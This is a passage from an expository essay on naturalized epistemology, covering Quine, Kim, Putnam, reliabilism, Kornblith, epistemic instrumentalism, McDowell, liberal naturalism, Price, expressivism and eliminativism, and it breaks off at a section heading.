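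W. V. Quine, a logician at Harvard, rejected both. His *Epistemology Naturalized* (1969) began from the failure of an older project to base our knowledge of nature on sense experience. Its proponents wanted to *prove* truths about the world from truths about experience, and to *define* talk of physical things in terms of experience.

David Hume showed in the eighteenth century that observations can't prove even a modest generalisation, because it covers more cases than anyone has observed. Quine thought nobody had made any progress on this problem since.

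The definitions looked more promising. Rudolf Carnap came closest to providing them in 1928, using only sense experience, logic and set theory. If he had succeeded, he would have shown that we could in principle do without physical concepts, which would have removed any doubt about their legitimacy. But a crucial step required him to assign colours and other sensory qualities to places in physical space, and he could only list aims that the assignment should meet as well as possible, to be revised as experience grew. That may be good advice, but it doesn't provide a way to translate a sentence about a table into sentences about experience.

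Quine's explanation was that a single statement about the world usually implies nothing by itself about what we will experience. Suppose I believe that water boils at 100°C, and my thermometer reads 97 when the pan boils. I can give up my belief about water, decide that the thermometer is wrong, or remember that I am halfway up a mountain, where water boils at a lower temperature. The reading counts against the whole group of beliefs that led me to expect 100, but I can't tell from it which of them is false. If evidence works this way, statements about the world can't be translated one by one into statements about experience.

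Quine asked, "Why not settle for psychology?" and proposed that epistemologists study a human being as a physical system. Light of various frequencies strikes the person's eyes, and in time the person describes a three-dimensional world and its history. This description goes far beyond the stimulation, and researchers can try to find out how people get from one to the other. Quine pointed out that listeners sort an endless variety of speech sounds into about thirty standard ones. He suggested that perception in general might rely on a limited "alphabet" of this sort, which experiments could identify.

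An obvious objection is that this is circular, since psychology is one of the sciences whose reliability we wanted to check. Quine replied that circularity matters only if we hope to prove science from something more certain. To understand how observation and theory are connected, he said, we may use whatever information we have. He compared us to a sailor who has to rebuild his boat while staying afloat in it, an image he took from the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath.

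He did keep the traditional idea that observation is the evidence for science, but he redefined observation. An observation sentence is one on which all speakers of a language give the same verdict when they receive the same stimulation. "That's an X-ray tube" fails this test among the general population, because only some people know what one looks like, though it may pass among physicists.

### Kim and Putnam on what Quine left out

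In *What Is "Naturalized Epistemology"?* (1988), Jaegwon Kim accepted nearly everything Quine said about the failure of the older project but thought that very little followed from it. He argued that the search for certainty was only one attempt to say when a belief is justified. Someone who gives it up can still hold that evidence makes a theory probable, or that beliefs support one another by fitting together. Quine proposed to drop the question of justification. Kim replied that knowledge requires justification, so knowledge would have to be dropped too, and it would then be unclear why the remaining study should count as epistemology. He also asked why an epistemologist who thinks the old subject is impossible should take up psychology rather than an unrelated field such as ornithology.

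Quine said that his new subject would still examine how evidence relates to theory. Kim replied that it would examine a different relation between the same things. The laws that connect sensory stimulation with belief presumably vary between species, depending on how each processes information, but how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis does not.

This seems right as a criticism of the 1969 essay. Kim also argued, more ambitiously, that psychologists cannot find out what people believe without using norms of rationality. To interpret a stranger's words, I have to assume that her beliefs mostly make sense in light of one another, and keep checking my interpretation against what it would be reasonable for her to think. On this view, a science that used no such norms would not be about beliefs.

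I don't think a naturalist has to accept this. When I predict that a chess program will protect its queen, I rely on a standard of good play, but my prediction is still a factual claim about what the program will do. Perhaps psychologists likewise need only the assumption that people in fact reason tolerably well, which could turn out false. Kim can answer that psychologists still need to know what reasoning well is, and that they could not learn this from Quine's psychology.

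Putnam (1982), in *Why reason can't be naturalized*, had already gone further than Kim. He thought that trying to eliminate the normative was a kind of mental suicide. If we give up the notions of justification and good reason entirely, he argued, truth as Quine understood it gives us no standard for judging what we assert. Quine accepted the logician Alfred Tarski's account, on which calling "snow is white" true amounts to asserting that snow is white. Nothing would then make our statements right or wrong, and they would be just noises that we are disposed to make.

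Putnam's argument works best against Quine. A naturalist who thinks truth is a real relation between sentences and the world can say that statements are right when they stand in that relation. Putnam thought this idea of truth was incoherent. He held that truth is what it would be rational to accept in good enough conditions, and that anyone who gives up rationality therefore loses truth too. Many philosophers reject Putnam's view of truth, and his conclusion doesn't follow without it.

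### Norms as engineering

Putnam also reported that Quine had repeatedly told him he didn't mean to exclude the normative. Quine said so in print in 1986, in a reply to the philosopher Morton White. Normative epistemology, he wrote, is a branch of engineering, "the technology of truth-seeking". It draws on statistics to avoid the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a run of red makes black more likely on the next spin. It also draws on psychology to guard against optical illusions and wishful thinking, and on physics to discount reports of the occult. The "ought" in this kind of advice is only an engineer's "ought", as in how thick a beam ought to be. Once we state the goal, it becomes a factual claim about what will achieve that goal.

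Scholars dispute whether this was a change of mind. Johnsen (2014), in *Reclaiming Quine's epistemology*, argues that Quine's theory was thoroughly normative and that he had given up only on reconstructing science from experience. If so, Quine was partly to blame for being misread. *How to Read "Epistemology Naturalized"* concedes that his question about settling for psychology "muddies the water".

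The engineering reply shows that a scientific theory can have normative consequences. Wrenn (2006) points out in *Epistemology as Engineering?* that anyone who accepts Newton's mechanics must agree that a rocket with enough fuel to escape the Earth's gravity is better for space travel than one without. But he finds that the reply answers only the four simplest of seven versions of the objection. Engineers can explain how to reach a goal without showing that it is worth reaching. There may be true advice about how to get the most out of heroin, but most of us think nobody ought to follow it. If the norms of belief depend on the goal of truth, somebody has to explain why that goal is worth having, or why the norms apply to people who do not have it.

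### Reliable processes

Most philosophers who call themselves naturalists about knowledge want to keep the idea of justification and explain what it consists in. Alvin Goldman's "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979) is the best-known attempt. Goldman noticed that the processes we regard as bad ways to form beliefs, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, mostly produce false beliefs, while good ones, such as perception in decent light, mostly produce true ones. So he proposed that a belief is justified if it was formed by a process that mostly produces true beliefs. This view is called reliabilism.

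Reasoning needs slightly different treatment, because a good argument from false premises can lead to a false conclusion. Goldman required that reasoning be *conditionally* reliable, meaning that it mostly yields truths when it starts from truths. The card machine meets this standard perfectly. A belief reached by inference is justified if the process is conditionally reliable and the beliefs it started from were justified. Those beliefs may rest on others, but the chain eventually reaches beliefs that come from processes like perception, which do not take other beliefs as inputs. The definition does not use words like "reasonable" or "good evidence".

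Kim thought this was closer to Descartes than to Quine. Descartes too tried to say what makes a belief justified, and on one reading his answer was psychological, because it depended on whether anyone could doubt the belief while attending to it. One can state the conditions for justification in purely factual terms and still treat justification as fully normative. Kim believed such conditions must exist because he thought justification supervenes on natural facts.

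Several cases suggest that reliability isn't the right condition. Putnam imagined that Tibetan Buddhism is true and that the Dalai Lama is infallible about faith and morals. Somebody who believes whatever the Dalai Lama says on these subjects has a perfectly reliable method. But suppose this person's only reason for trusting the Dalai Lama is that the Dalai Lama says he is never wrong. These beliefs do not seem rational, even though they are all true.

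Goldman partly answered this by adding that a belief is not justified if the person had another reliable process available that would have led him to drop it. The follower could have noticed that people who vouch for their own infallibility are usually wrong. This condition helps if many people have falsely claimed to be infallible, but it helps less if the Dalai Lama is the only person who has ever made such a claim.

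In the opposite case, a powerful demon deceives a person so that nearly all her beliefs about her surroundings are false, though her experiences are just like ours and she reasons as carefully as we do. Her belief-forming processes are unreliable, but it seems harsh to call her beliefs unjustified. Reliabilists have replied that justification depends on how these processes would perform in normal circumstances, or that there are two kinds of justification and she has one of them. Either reply might be true, though both look somewhat as if they were devised to fit the example.

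There is also a technical problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed in 1998. When a woman sees from her window that the street is wet, she is using vision, vision through glass, vision in the early morning, and the process of forming beliefs about streets. These differ in reliability, and nothing in the theory determines which one counts. If we choose the process that gives the right verdict, we are relying on the notion we were meant to explain. A naturalist can reasonably hope that psychologists will identify the processes that brains really use, but until they do, the theory is partly unfinished.

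### Knowledge as a natural kind

Hilary Kornblith, Goldman's most naturalistic ally, thinks philosophers shouldn't test definitions against imaginary cases. Chemists found out what gold is by examining samples and finding what they had in common, not by asking when people would call something "gold". In *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002), Kornblith argues that knowledge, like gold, is a natural kind, a grouping that exists whether or not anybody has a concept of it, and that the scientists who study animal behaviour are the ones who study it.

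A piping plover that sees a predator near its nest will lead it away by pretending to have a broken wing. The plover's beliefs and wants are enough to explain what it does on one occasion, since it would do the same if it were mistaken about the predator. But biologists also want to explain why plovers have the capacity to form such beliefs. Plovers have it because it is reliable, and reliable information about predators helps them raise their young. Kornblith concludes that knowledge, in humans as in other animals, is true belief produced by a reliable capacity of this kind.

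Critics reply that human beings can ask whether their evidence is good, and that knowledge in the full sense requires this. Kornblith answers that if every belief needed a further check, the checks would need checking too, and that people who examine their own reasoning often just become more confident in their mistakes. These are fair points against requiring reflection for all knowledge. A harder question for him is why anyone *ought* to have knowledge. Iron pyrites looks like gold but violates no standard by not being gold, whereas a belief based on wishful thinking does seem to fall short of one. Describing the natural kind doesn't explain what gives that standard its authority.

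### Does evidence bind people who do not care?

Kornblith, like Quine, answers that the authority comes from our goals. This view, called epistemic instrumentalism, holds that people ought to follow the evidence because doing so serves some goal they have. It appeals to naturalists because it seems to leave nothing mysterious about "ought", which it explains using only people's goals and facts about what promotes them.

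Thomas Kelly raised the standard objection in "Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality" (2003). Most people don't care whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, but anyone who comes across strong evidence that he was has a reason to believe it. Sometimes people even want not to know. Suppose a man is looking forward to a film and a stranger on the bus gives away the ending. Believing the stranger serves none of the man's goals and frustrates one. He still has excellent reason to think the film ends that way, and it would be irrational to think it doesn't, so his reason can't depend on his goals.

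An instrumentalist might reply that everyone has the general goal of believing what is true. Kelly doubts this, and he seems to be right. People want the truth about many things, but hardly anyone wants it about everything. The man on the bus, for example, would have preferred not to learn this truth.

Kornblith's better reply is that people need true beliefs to work out how to get whatever they want. Even someone who wants only money, and doesn't care about truth for its own sake, needs true beliefs about how to get it. So anyone with goals has a reason to form beliefs reliably. People can't easily make exceptions for subjects that seem useless, because they often can't tell which facts will be useful until they have learned them. A habit of ignoring unwelcome evidence might also be bad policy.

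This explains why following evidence is a good habit, but it is less clear that it explains the particular case. A policy can be worth having even if following it sometimes does no good, and someone who sees that he is in such a case may ask why he should follow it. Kelly's opponents can reply that the man has no real reason to believe the stranger. On this view, his refusal would break a generally useful rule, and we call it irrational because we have learned to apply that rule without exceptions, much as we call a chess move illegal whether or not the player cares about chess. This reply is consistent, but it requires denying what most people find obvious in the example, that the evidence itself gives him a reason.

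Christopher Cowie responded with a problem for Kelly's side in "In Defence of Instrumentalism about Epistemic Normativity" (2014). Believing what the evidence supports is nearly always useful. If our reasons to do so have nothing to do with usefulness, it is a remarkable coincidence that what we have reason to believe is so often useful to believe. Kelly's side could answer that it isn't a coincidence, since evidence points to truth and truth is generally useful. That explains why following evidence is useful, but Cowie wants to know why we should also have a separate reason to follow it.

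More recently, some instrumentalists have appealed to the goals of groups rather than individuals. People depend on one another for information, and a community does better if its members follow the evidence even on subjects that bore them, because someone else may need to ask. On this view, the man on the bus has a reason to believe the stranger because he belongs to a community with an interest in reliable informants. This explains Kelly's examples rather well, but it has more trouble with a community that would be happier deceived. Even if a sect's shared aims depend on its members not noticing that a prophecy has failed, the failure still seems to give them a reason to stop believing it.

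Harvey Siegel has defended a different objection for decades and returns to it in *Epistemic Rationality* (Siegel 2019). To pursue a goal rationally, a person needs good reason to think that the means they choose will work. If reasons for belief always depended on goals, this one would too, and we would have to ask what goal it served. Siegel concludes that some evidence must count in favour of a belief regardless of what anyone wants.

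The naturalist can reply that whether a method leads to truth is a fact that doesn't depend on anyone having reason to believe it. So explaining what makes the advice correct need not lead to a regress. A regress arises only if we try to justify the advice to someone who refuses to trust any method, and no theory can justify it to such a person. But the naturalist is assuming that people ought to adopt effective means to their ends. This is itself an "ought" claim, so an instrumentalist who wants to explain every epistemic "ought" by facts about goals and methods still has to say what makes it true.

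## Naturalism without reducing reasons to scientific facts

Instrumentalists leave an "ought" unexplained, and some philosophers conclude that it was a mistake to try to explain it by natural facts. These philosophers reject gods, souls and anything else supernatural, and they accept what scientists have found out about brains and evolution. But they deny that when we call the woman's inference from the wet street good, we are reporting a scientific fact or one that reduces to scientific facts. Some think we are reporting another kind of fact that still belongs to nature, and others think we are expressing a plan or an attitude.

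### Sellars on knowing and describing

Both groups learned from Wilfrid Sellars. In his 1956 essay "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind", Sellars imagined a man, Jones, who looks at something green and says "This is green". A machine could print "green" just as reliably, but Sellars held that Jones's report expresses knowledge only if Jones also knows that such reports are reliable signs of green things in normal light. So when we call Jones's state knowledge, we are placing it "in the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, and not giving an empirical description of it.

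This looks circular, because Jones could hardly have learned that his reports are reliable without first observing some green things. Sellars answered that Jones can now remember earlier reports and cite them as evidence, even though they did not count as knowledge when he made them. As a child, he said "green" in front of green things without knowing whether his reports were reliable. The answer is consistent, but it means that small children know much less than we usually suppose, and that Kornblith's plover knows nothing.

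In *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man*, Sellars described two pictures of human beings in the world. The manifest image contains the people and things of ordinary life, and includes everything one can learn by careful observation and statistics, such as the correlation between rain and wet streets. The scientific image adds things nobody can perceive, such as molecules, to explain what we perceive. Sellars wanted philosophers to fuse the two images, as a stereoscope fuses two photographs into one scene, but he did not treat them as equals. For describing and explaining the world, he wrote, science is "the measure of all things", and he was prepared to say that the coloured objects of common sense do not exist.

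This leaves the place of reasons unclear. Sellars did not see thoughts themselves as a great obstacle. If we follow a foreign chess game by telegraph, we know the players' moves but not what the pieces are made of. Similarly, he argued, our concept of a thought describes the role it plays, and what plays that role could be a process in the brain.

Persons were harder, because they have duties and answer to standards. Sellars believed he could prove that nobody could rebuild the concept of a person from scientific concepts, but he only hinted at the proof. His solution was that when we call a creature a person, we not only describe it but also count it as one of us, a member of a community that shares intentions of the form "we shall do this in circumstances like these". To think such a thought is to have an intention, which does not compete with physics. On this account, people who call the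 woman's inference good are expressing a shared intention to treat wet streets as evidence of rain unless something suggests another cause.

### McDowell and second nature

John McDowell adopted Sellars's concept of the space of reasons but not his view that science is the final authority on what exists. He set out the main idea of his book *Mind and World* (1994) in a lecture at Münster, published in Willaschek (2000), *Reason and Nature*.

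McDowell begins with two thoughts that many philosophers find attractive. One is that our thinking is about the world only if it answers to experience. If someone believes the street is wet, then looks again and sees that it is dry, she should give up her belief. The other is that an experience is an effect of the world on someone's senses, and hence a natural event, and that a merely natural event can't justify anything. Together they imply that nobody can think about the world at all. McDowell thinks Quine accepted both thoughts when he wrote of a "tribunal of experience" but took experience to be the stimulation of nerve endings. Davidson avoided the conclusion by giving up the first thought. He held that experiences cause beliefs but that only other beliefs can justify them.

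McDowell gives up the second thought. He distinguishes two ways of making sense of something. We can show that it is an instance of what generally happens, as natural scientists do, or that it was reasonable, given the considerations for and against it. He agrees with Sellars that the second kind of understanding does not reduce to the first. But he thinks it is a mistake to assume that only what we understand in the first way is natural. Human beings are animals who acquire a second nature through upbringing, above all by learning a language. Once they have it, their experiences can have the same content as judgements. The woman sees *that the street is wet*, and this is both an event in the life of an animal and a reason for her to think that it rained.

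In *Naturalism in the Philosophy of Mind* (2013), McDowell contrasts a "restrictive" naturalism with a "liberal" one. He accepts that we can study how the brain enables someone to think about an object, but distinguishes this from finding out what thinking about an object is. So a neuroscientist can explain how light from the street led to the woman's belief, but to explain the belief as an *inference*, we have to show that it was a sensible conclusion from what she saw.

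McDowell calls the rival view "bald naturalism". As Wright (1996) explains, bald naturalists try to show that reason and thought are part of the world of scientific law under another description, or that they need nothing beyond that world. Fodor complained in the London Review of Books that it is not clear why McDowell thinks they must fail. The complaint is fair because two kinds of explanation can concern the same kind of fact. The card machine's steps, for example, have both a physical and a logical explanation, and few people would infer that it contains anything beyond its switches and cards.

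Macdonald, in *The Two Natures*, objects that biologists already explain things without subsuming them under laws. They say, for example, that a heart is supposed to pump blood and is defective if it doesn't. If second nature is a product of normal human development, perhaps biologists can explain it the same way. McDowell had replied to a similar objection that second nature counts as natural as long as it isn't supernatural. He compared learning to respond to reasons with acquiring adult sexual characteristics at puberty, since both are part of normal maturation. Macdonald asks why science can explain puberty but not responsiveness to reasons if the two are so alike.

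The likely answer is that the woman can ask whether a wet street is good evidence and change her mind, whereas a defective heart can't consider whether it ought to be pumping. This difference is real, but Macdonald points out that biological functions can come from trial-and-error learning as well as the evolution of species, since learning also selects some behaviour and discards the rest. McDowell would need to show that no such selection process could produce a creature that assesses its evidence.

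### Liberal naturalism

De Caro and Macarthur (2004) turned McDowell's approach into a general programme, presented as a non-reductive naturalism with a more inclusive conception of nature. De Caro (2023), in *Between the Placement Problem and the Reconciliation Problem*, defines it by three claims. Some real things do not reduce to the things scientists study but are compatible with them. Some ways of understanding, such as introspection and conceptual analysis, do not reduce to scientific understanding but are compatible with it. On some questions, philosophy differs from science in content, method and purpose but should not conflict with it. Macarthur's example of something natural but non-scientific is a work of art. Scientists can study a painting, but our reason for believing that paintings exist is not that a successful theory requires them.

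De Caro argues that this removes what Huw Price named the "placement problem", the problem of finding room for morality, meaning and the like in the world scientists describe. Other naturalists reduce such things, deny that they exist or declare them mysteries beyond human understanding. Liberal naturalists think these things never needed scientific justification. But De Caro admits that liberal naturalists have a "reconciliation problem" instead, because they must explain how the ordinary and scientific views of the world are related.

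Some philosophers say that the scientific view of people and the view of them as reasoners use unrelated concepts and so never conflict. They then have to explain how both can be views of one world, since the person who draws an inference is also the person whose neurons fire. Others say that reasoning emerges from physical conditions in a way that nobody can predict or explain from the parts, but calling it emergent doesn't make it less mysterious.

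De Caro favours global supervenience, which compares whole worlds, because what a person thinks may depend on her surroundings as well as her brain. He argues that it doesn't imply reduction, since endlessly many physical arrangements could underlie a single belief. He answers the complaint that supervenience explains nothing by saying that causation explains nothing either in the strict sense of "explain", and that supervenience does explain in a looser sense. This doesn't quite meet the complaint, which is that nobody has said why the supervenience holds. A reductionist could say why, at least in principle.

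### Whether the position is stable

In a 2007 review of the collection edited by De Caro and Macarthur, Ram Neta argued that there is no room for liberal naturalism. If the sciences can account for reasons, the liberal naturalist is an ordinary scientific naturalist. If they can't, the liberal naturalist believes in something beyond nature as the sciences describe it, which naturalists are supposed to deny.

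The usual reply is that something can be beyond the sciences without being supernatural. Scientists don't posit contracts or jokes, but nobody thinks these are supernatural. De Caro adds that liberal naturalists reject both what contradicts science and additions to areas that scientists already explain well. This rules out intelligent design, the theory that a higher intelligence guides evolution, because natural selection explains the same facts without one.

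However, the test has trouble with Descartes' immaterial soul, which De Caro also wants to exclude. Liberal naturalists say that the sciences do not explain thought and consciousness well, so a soul would not be an addition to something already well explained. They could answer that physiologists already explain bodily movement without souls, but that answer relies on the causal closure of the physical, so they would then have to explain how reasons affect what people do.

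A related charge is that liberal naturalism is just non-naturalism under a more respectable name. Non-naturalism is the view that facts about reasons are real but not natural. Global supervenience does not distinguish the two positions, since G. E. Moore, the best-known non-naturalist in ethics, accepted that values supervene on other facts. De Caro mentions Moore's view to reassure liberal naturalists who fear that supervenience concedes too much to science, but it also shows that accepting supervenience is not enough to make someone a naturalist.

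McDowell disagrees substantially with some non-naturalists because he rejects what he calls "rampant platonism", the view that the structure of reasons is fixed independently of anything human and that we somehow gain access to it. He thinks we can understand reasons only from within the kind of life that human upbringing makes possible. This makes it less puzzling how people come to know about reasons, but it may also make it harder to say that wet streets were evidence of rain before anyone had such an upbringing, or would be evidence for creatures brought up very differently.

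Raleigh, in *The Emptiness of Naturalism*, thinks the dispute about the name is merely verbal. If we discovered that ghosts exist, one person might say that nature includes ghosts and another that reality includes something outside nature, and it wouldn't matter who was right. The important question would be whether ghosts are made of familiar particles or require something fundamentally new. If Raleigh is right, calling liberal naturalism "non-naturalism renamed" is no objection to what liberal naturalists believe. But then they can't use the word "naturalism" as evidence that their view fits well with science. The substantive question is still whether facts about reasons are something over and above the physical facts.

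The most serious problem concerns causation. If nerve firings are enough to move the woman's hand, a liberal naturalist has to say what her reason contributed. Davidson could say that her reason *is* a brain event. McDowell does not accept this identification, but he thinks that reasons can be causes and that causal relations can hold outside the domain of scientific law. In *Causality in a McDowellian World*, McKay (2014) admires McDowell's general outlook but finds it inconsistent about how minds affect the physical world.

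A liberal naturalist could adopt Yablo's reply that the woman's belief is the proportional cause of what she does. This is probably the naturalist's best option, but it again requires an explanation of supervenience to show that the belief is not a second, independent cause. The emergentist version is worse off, because causal closure is false if emergent reasons have their own power to move bodies, and it is hard to see what they do if they lack it.

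### Price's subject naturalism

Price thinks the placement problem starts from a mistaken picture of language. He compares this picture to a child's sticker book, in which each sticker has to go on the matching outline. Philosophers treat true statements as the stickers and the world that scientists describe as the page. "The street is wet" has an obvious outline, but "Her inference is good" doesn't, so they argue about whether to find one for it, throw it away or draw a new outline on the page.

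In "Naturalism without Representationalism" (2004), Price calls this approach "object naturalism" and proposes "subject naturalism" in its place. A subject naturalist starts from what scientists tell us about *ourselves*. We are social animals who talk, and we can ask why we came to talk about reasons and what we do with such talk. The woman's neighbours may act on her word, so they care how she reached her conclusion. They challenge and correct one another by calling inferences good or bad, and over time they come to share more reliable beliefs. We can explain all this without mentioning an extra item in the world called the goodness of an inference.

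Price argues that object naturalists need this kind of study before they can begin. They assume that the words "good inference" stand for something and then look for it. But whether words work that way is a question about human speakers, and Price doubts that a scientific account of speakers will need the assumption. His view of truth is close to Quine's, so he can call "her inference is good" true without having to find anything that it corresponds to.

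Routledge's 2022 handbook of liberal naturalism, edited by De Caro and Macarthur, lists Price's subject naturalism as a related view. But Price says that philosophers should defer to science where their concerns overlap, and De Caro disagrees. De Caro points out that Galileo accepted the Copernican system partly because of a metaphysical conviction that the world is geometrically simple. He also notes that the same conviction led Galileo to reject Kepler's elliptical orbits. The example therefore shows that philosophy influences science, but not that scientists should trust philosophy.

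Simon Blackburn, who agrees with Price about much else, objects to extending this approach to all language, as Price wants to. To explain why people talk about rain, we have to mention rain, since it falls on them and they need to warn one another about it. Talk of rain therefore seems to match something in the world. Price answers that "represent" has two senses. A state can represent by keeping track of something in its surroundings, as a fuel gauge does, or by having a place in a network of inferences. Talk of rain represents in both senses, and talk of good reasons perhaps only in the second. The distinction is sensible, but it brings back much of the contrast Price had hoped to drop, between describing the world and doing something else with language.

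Critics also suspect that the account relies on the norms it was meant to explain, because describing people who correct one another seems to require saying what is correct. Price can reply that an anthropologist can report what a community *treats* as correct without endorsing it.

### Expressivism

Blackburn and the American philosopher Allan Gibbard hold, more specifically, that people use normative language to express attitudes or plans rather than to describe facts. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard suggests that to think someone ought to do something is to plan to do it if in her position. Someone who says that the woman ought to conclude that it rained expresses a plan to conclude this given the same evidence. An expressivist can accept everything in science, including causal closure. She denies only that there is a normative fact left over to explain, so she does not need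 to reduce such facts or add them to nature.

This gives the expressivist an answer to C. S. Lewis, who asked how anyone could believe something *because* the evidence supports it. On the expressivist's view, someone who says this about the woman is describing how she responds to evidence, which has ordinary physical causes, and also endorsing that way of responding. The endorsement is the speaker's, and it isn't meant to add another cause of her belief alongside her nerve cells. Lewis would say that evidential support then makes no difference to what she believes. The expressivist agrees that it isn't a cause, and thinks it was a mistake to expect it to be one.

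A common objection is that expressivism makes good reasoning depend on what we happen to approve of, so that inferring rain from dry streets would be a good inference if everyone came to approve of it. Blackburn replies that whether it would be good is itself a normative question, and he answers no. He disapproves of such inferences wherever they occur, including in communities that approve of them. He calls his programme "quasi-realism" because it starts only from attitudes but aims to earn the right to say such ordinary things, and even to speak of normative truth.

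### Normative words inside "if" clauses

Peter Geach raised the best-known difficulty in the 1960s, drawing on Frege's point that one can use a sentence without asserting it.

1. If the woman ought to believe that it rained, she ought to believe that the washing on her line is wet.
2. She ought to believe that it rained.
3. So she ought to believe that the washing on her line is wet.

The argument is plainly valid. Someone who asserts premise 2 expresses a plan to believe, if in her position, that it rained. But someone who asserts premise 1 need not have that plan. He may think that the cleaning truck wet the street and that she ought not to believe that it rained. So "she ought to believe that it rained" cannot express the plan when it comes after "if". But if the words have different meanings in the two premises, the argument is invalid, like one that switches between two senses of "bank".

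Blackburn's first reply, in *Spreading the Word* (1984), was that a conditional of this kind expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes. Someone who asserts premise 1 disapproves of endorsing the belief about rain without also endorsing the belief about washing. If he accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion, he has the combination of attitudes he disapproves of. Critics answered that this does not explain why he has contradicted himself. A smoker who disapproves of smoking also fails to live up to his own standards, but he does not contradict himself.

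Gibbard's solution is closer to ordinary logic. Logicians often represent a statement's content by the possibilities it rules out. Gibbard adds plans, so that each possibility combines a complete description of the world with a complete plan for what to do and think in every situation. Even when the facts are held fixed, a plan for the woman's situation may require either belief, both or neither.

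| What the plan requires her to believe | Fits premise 1? | Fits premise 2? |
|---|---|---|
| That it rained and that the washing is wet | Yes | Yes |
| Only that it rained | No | Yes |
| Only that the washing is wet | Yes | No |
| Neither | Yes | No |

Only the first plan fits both premises, and it requires her to believe that the washing is wet, so the conclusion follows. "She ought to believe that it rained" contributes the same set of plans to both premises, those that require that belief. The method also handles sentences that mix facts and norms, such as "if the truck came, she ought not to believe that it rained".

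The remaining dispute is about whether Gibbard has explained inconsistency or assumed it. Three people might consider whether the woman ought to believe that it rained. The first thinks she ought to, the second is undecided, and the third has decided that she may either believe it or suspend judgement. The second and third both lack a plan to believe it in her position, but only the third *disagrees* with the first. Gibbard says that the third person has settled on permitting either response, and that permitting an alternative to a plan is a way of disagreeing with it. Mark Schroeder objects in *Being For* (2008) that this assumes the conflict between the two states of mind, which is what an expressivist needs to explain.

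Gibbard replies that everyone has to take disagreement for granted somewhere. We can say that believing it rained conflicts with believing it did not because the two beliefs can't both be true, but he thinks we understand this only because we already know what it is to disagree with someone. He may be right, but most philosophers find it obvious that two contradictory descriptions conflict and much less obvious that a plan conflicts with a permission, so expressivists have more to explain than their opponents.

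## The view that meaning and norms do not exist

Liberal naturalists and expressivists try to keep most of what people ordinarily say about reasons and meaning, but some naturalists do not. These naturalists agree with critics such as C. S. Lewis that science has no place for thoughts that are about things, or for facts about what anyone ought to do, and they conclude that neither exists. Eliminativism is the view that a supposed kind of thing, such as belief, does not exist. An error theory is the view that claims of a certain kind are meant to state facts but are all false, because the facts they need do not exist.

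### Belief as part of a failed theory

In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Churchland (1981) began with the way people explain one another's behaviour, for example by saying that a woman took her umbrella because she wanted to stay dry and believed that it would help. He argued that such explanations rely on rough laws. One is that people who believe P, and believe that if P then Q, will also believe Q unless they are confused or distracted. He compared this with the law that gives a gas's temperature from its pressure and volume, except that it uses logical relations between propositions instead of arithmetical relations between numbers. He called the body of such laws "folk psychology" and held that the word "belief" gets its meaning from its place in them.

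If folk psychology is a theory, it could be false, and Churchland gave several reasons to suspect that it is. It explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness or how a running fielder catches a ball. It describes learning as storing and handling beliefs, but infants first have to learn how to do that. It has hardly improved since Sophocles' time, and people have abandoned much of it, including their explanations of the wind by its anger and the moon by its jealousy. Its categories also do not seem to match those of chemistry, biology and neuroscience, which fit together well. Alchemy was in a similar position when modern chemistry developed, and chemists dropped the alchemists' spirits. Churchland thought neuroscientists might drop the concept of belief in the same way. He claimed only that this was a serious possibility, and Lycan describes the view's defenders as treating it as a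 plausible conjecture or a good bet.

Some of these complaints are better than others. Failing to explain sleep doesn't refute a theory of why people act as they do, just as failing to explain earthquakes doesn't refute a theory of the tides. The theory of why people act also makes some impressive predictions. If a friend says she will be at the station at noon, I can usually predict where she will be, which nobody could yet do by examining her neurons.

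Many philosophers also reply that "belief" names a role, so it doesn't matter if beliefs match no category in neuroscience. Churchland answered that an alchemist could have defended his spirits the same way, by saying that to be "ensouled by mercury" is just to be disposed to shine, to melt when heated and so on. The parody shows that defining something by its role doesn't protect a bad theory, but the claim that folk psychology is a bad theory still has to rest on the complaints above.

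### Rosenberg on clumps of matter

Alex Rosenberg, who happily accepts the label "scientism", gives a more direct argument in *The Atheist's Guide to Reality* (2011). Suppose someone thinks that Paris is the capital of France. Some neurons in her brain presumably store this information, and Rosenberg asks how they could be about Paris. They don't look like Paris, so they are not about it in the way a picture might be. Comparing them to a red octagon, which is about stopping, doesn't explain it either, he argues, because the octagon means "stop" only because drivers interpret it that way. Other neurons would have to interpret the Paris neurons, and to do that they would have to be about Paris themselves, which raises the same question again.

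The regress ends only if one clump of matter is about another just because of how it is arranged. Rosenberg thinks physics rules this out because everything consists of fermions and bosons, the two basic kinds of particle, and none of that stuff is about any other stuff. *A Guide to Reality, Part 14*, a 2014 blog post, quotes his conclusion that "nothing physical can be about anything". In his view, our thoughts only seem to be about things.

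The regress is a good argument against the idea that all content comes from interpretation. The appeal to physics is weaker, because an arrangement of particles can have properties that no single particle has, such as being alive. What neurons are about may also depend on their relations to other things, such as what makes them fire or what their firing is for, and not just on their own arrangement. Several theories try to account for content through such relations. Rosenberg thinks they fail, but he needs an argument for this beyond the appeal to physics.

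Rosenberg (2022) also appeals to neuroscience in *How to be an Eliminativist*, describing the brain cells that track a rat's position. Some fire according to the size and shape of its enclosure, and others according to its speed and direction. "Place cells" in the hippocampus combine these signals. Researchers can tell where the rat is and predict which path it will choose just from which place cells fire, in what order and how strongly. They find nothing resembling a belief. Human brains have the same kinds of cell, so Rosenberg infers that humans don't have beliefs either.

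Neuroscientists say that these cells "represent" places. Rosenberg replies that they mean only that the firing correlates with something outside the animal, or shares its structure, in a way that the brain uses. But Feser (2009), in *Rosenberg responds to his critics*, points out that a state can be directed at an object without saying anything about it in a sentence. So the lack of sentences in the brain does not show that its states are about nothing. If anything, the rat experiments suggest how a brain could have states that are about something, since the cells carry information about a place and the rat uses it to get there.

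Most people would say they can notice that their thoughts are about things. The philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson give the example "dogs dogs dog dog dogs". It sounds like nonsense until one learns that "dog" can be a verb meaning "follow". It then seems to mean that dogs that are followed by other dogs follow dogs too. Horgan and Tienson think the second hearing feels different because it has content. Rosenberg thinks it only comes with different mental images. He may be right that introspection is a poor guide here, but it is hard to see how a few images could explain why the hearer can now say who follows whom.

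### Cognitive suicide

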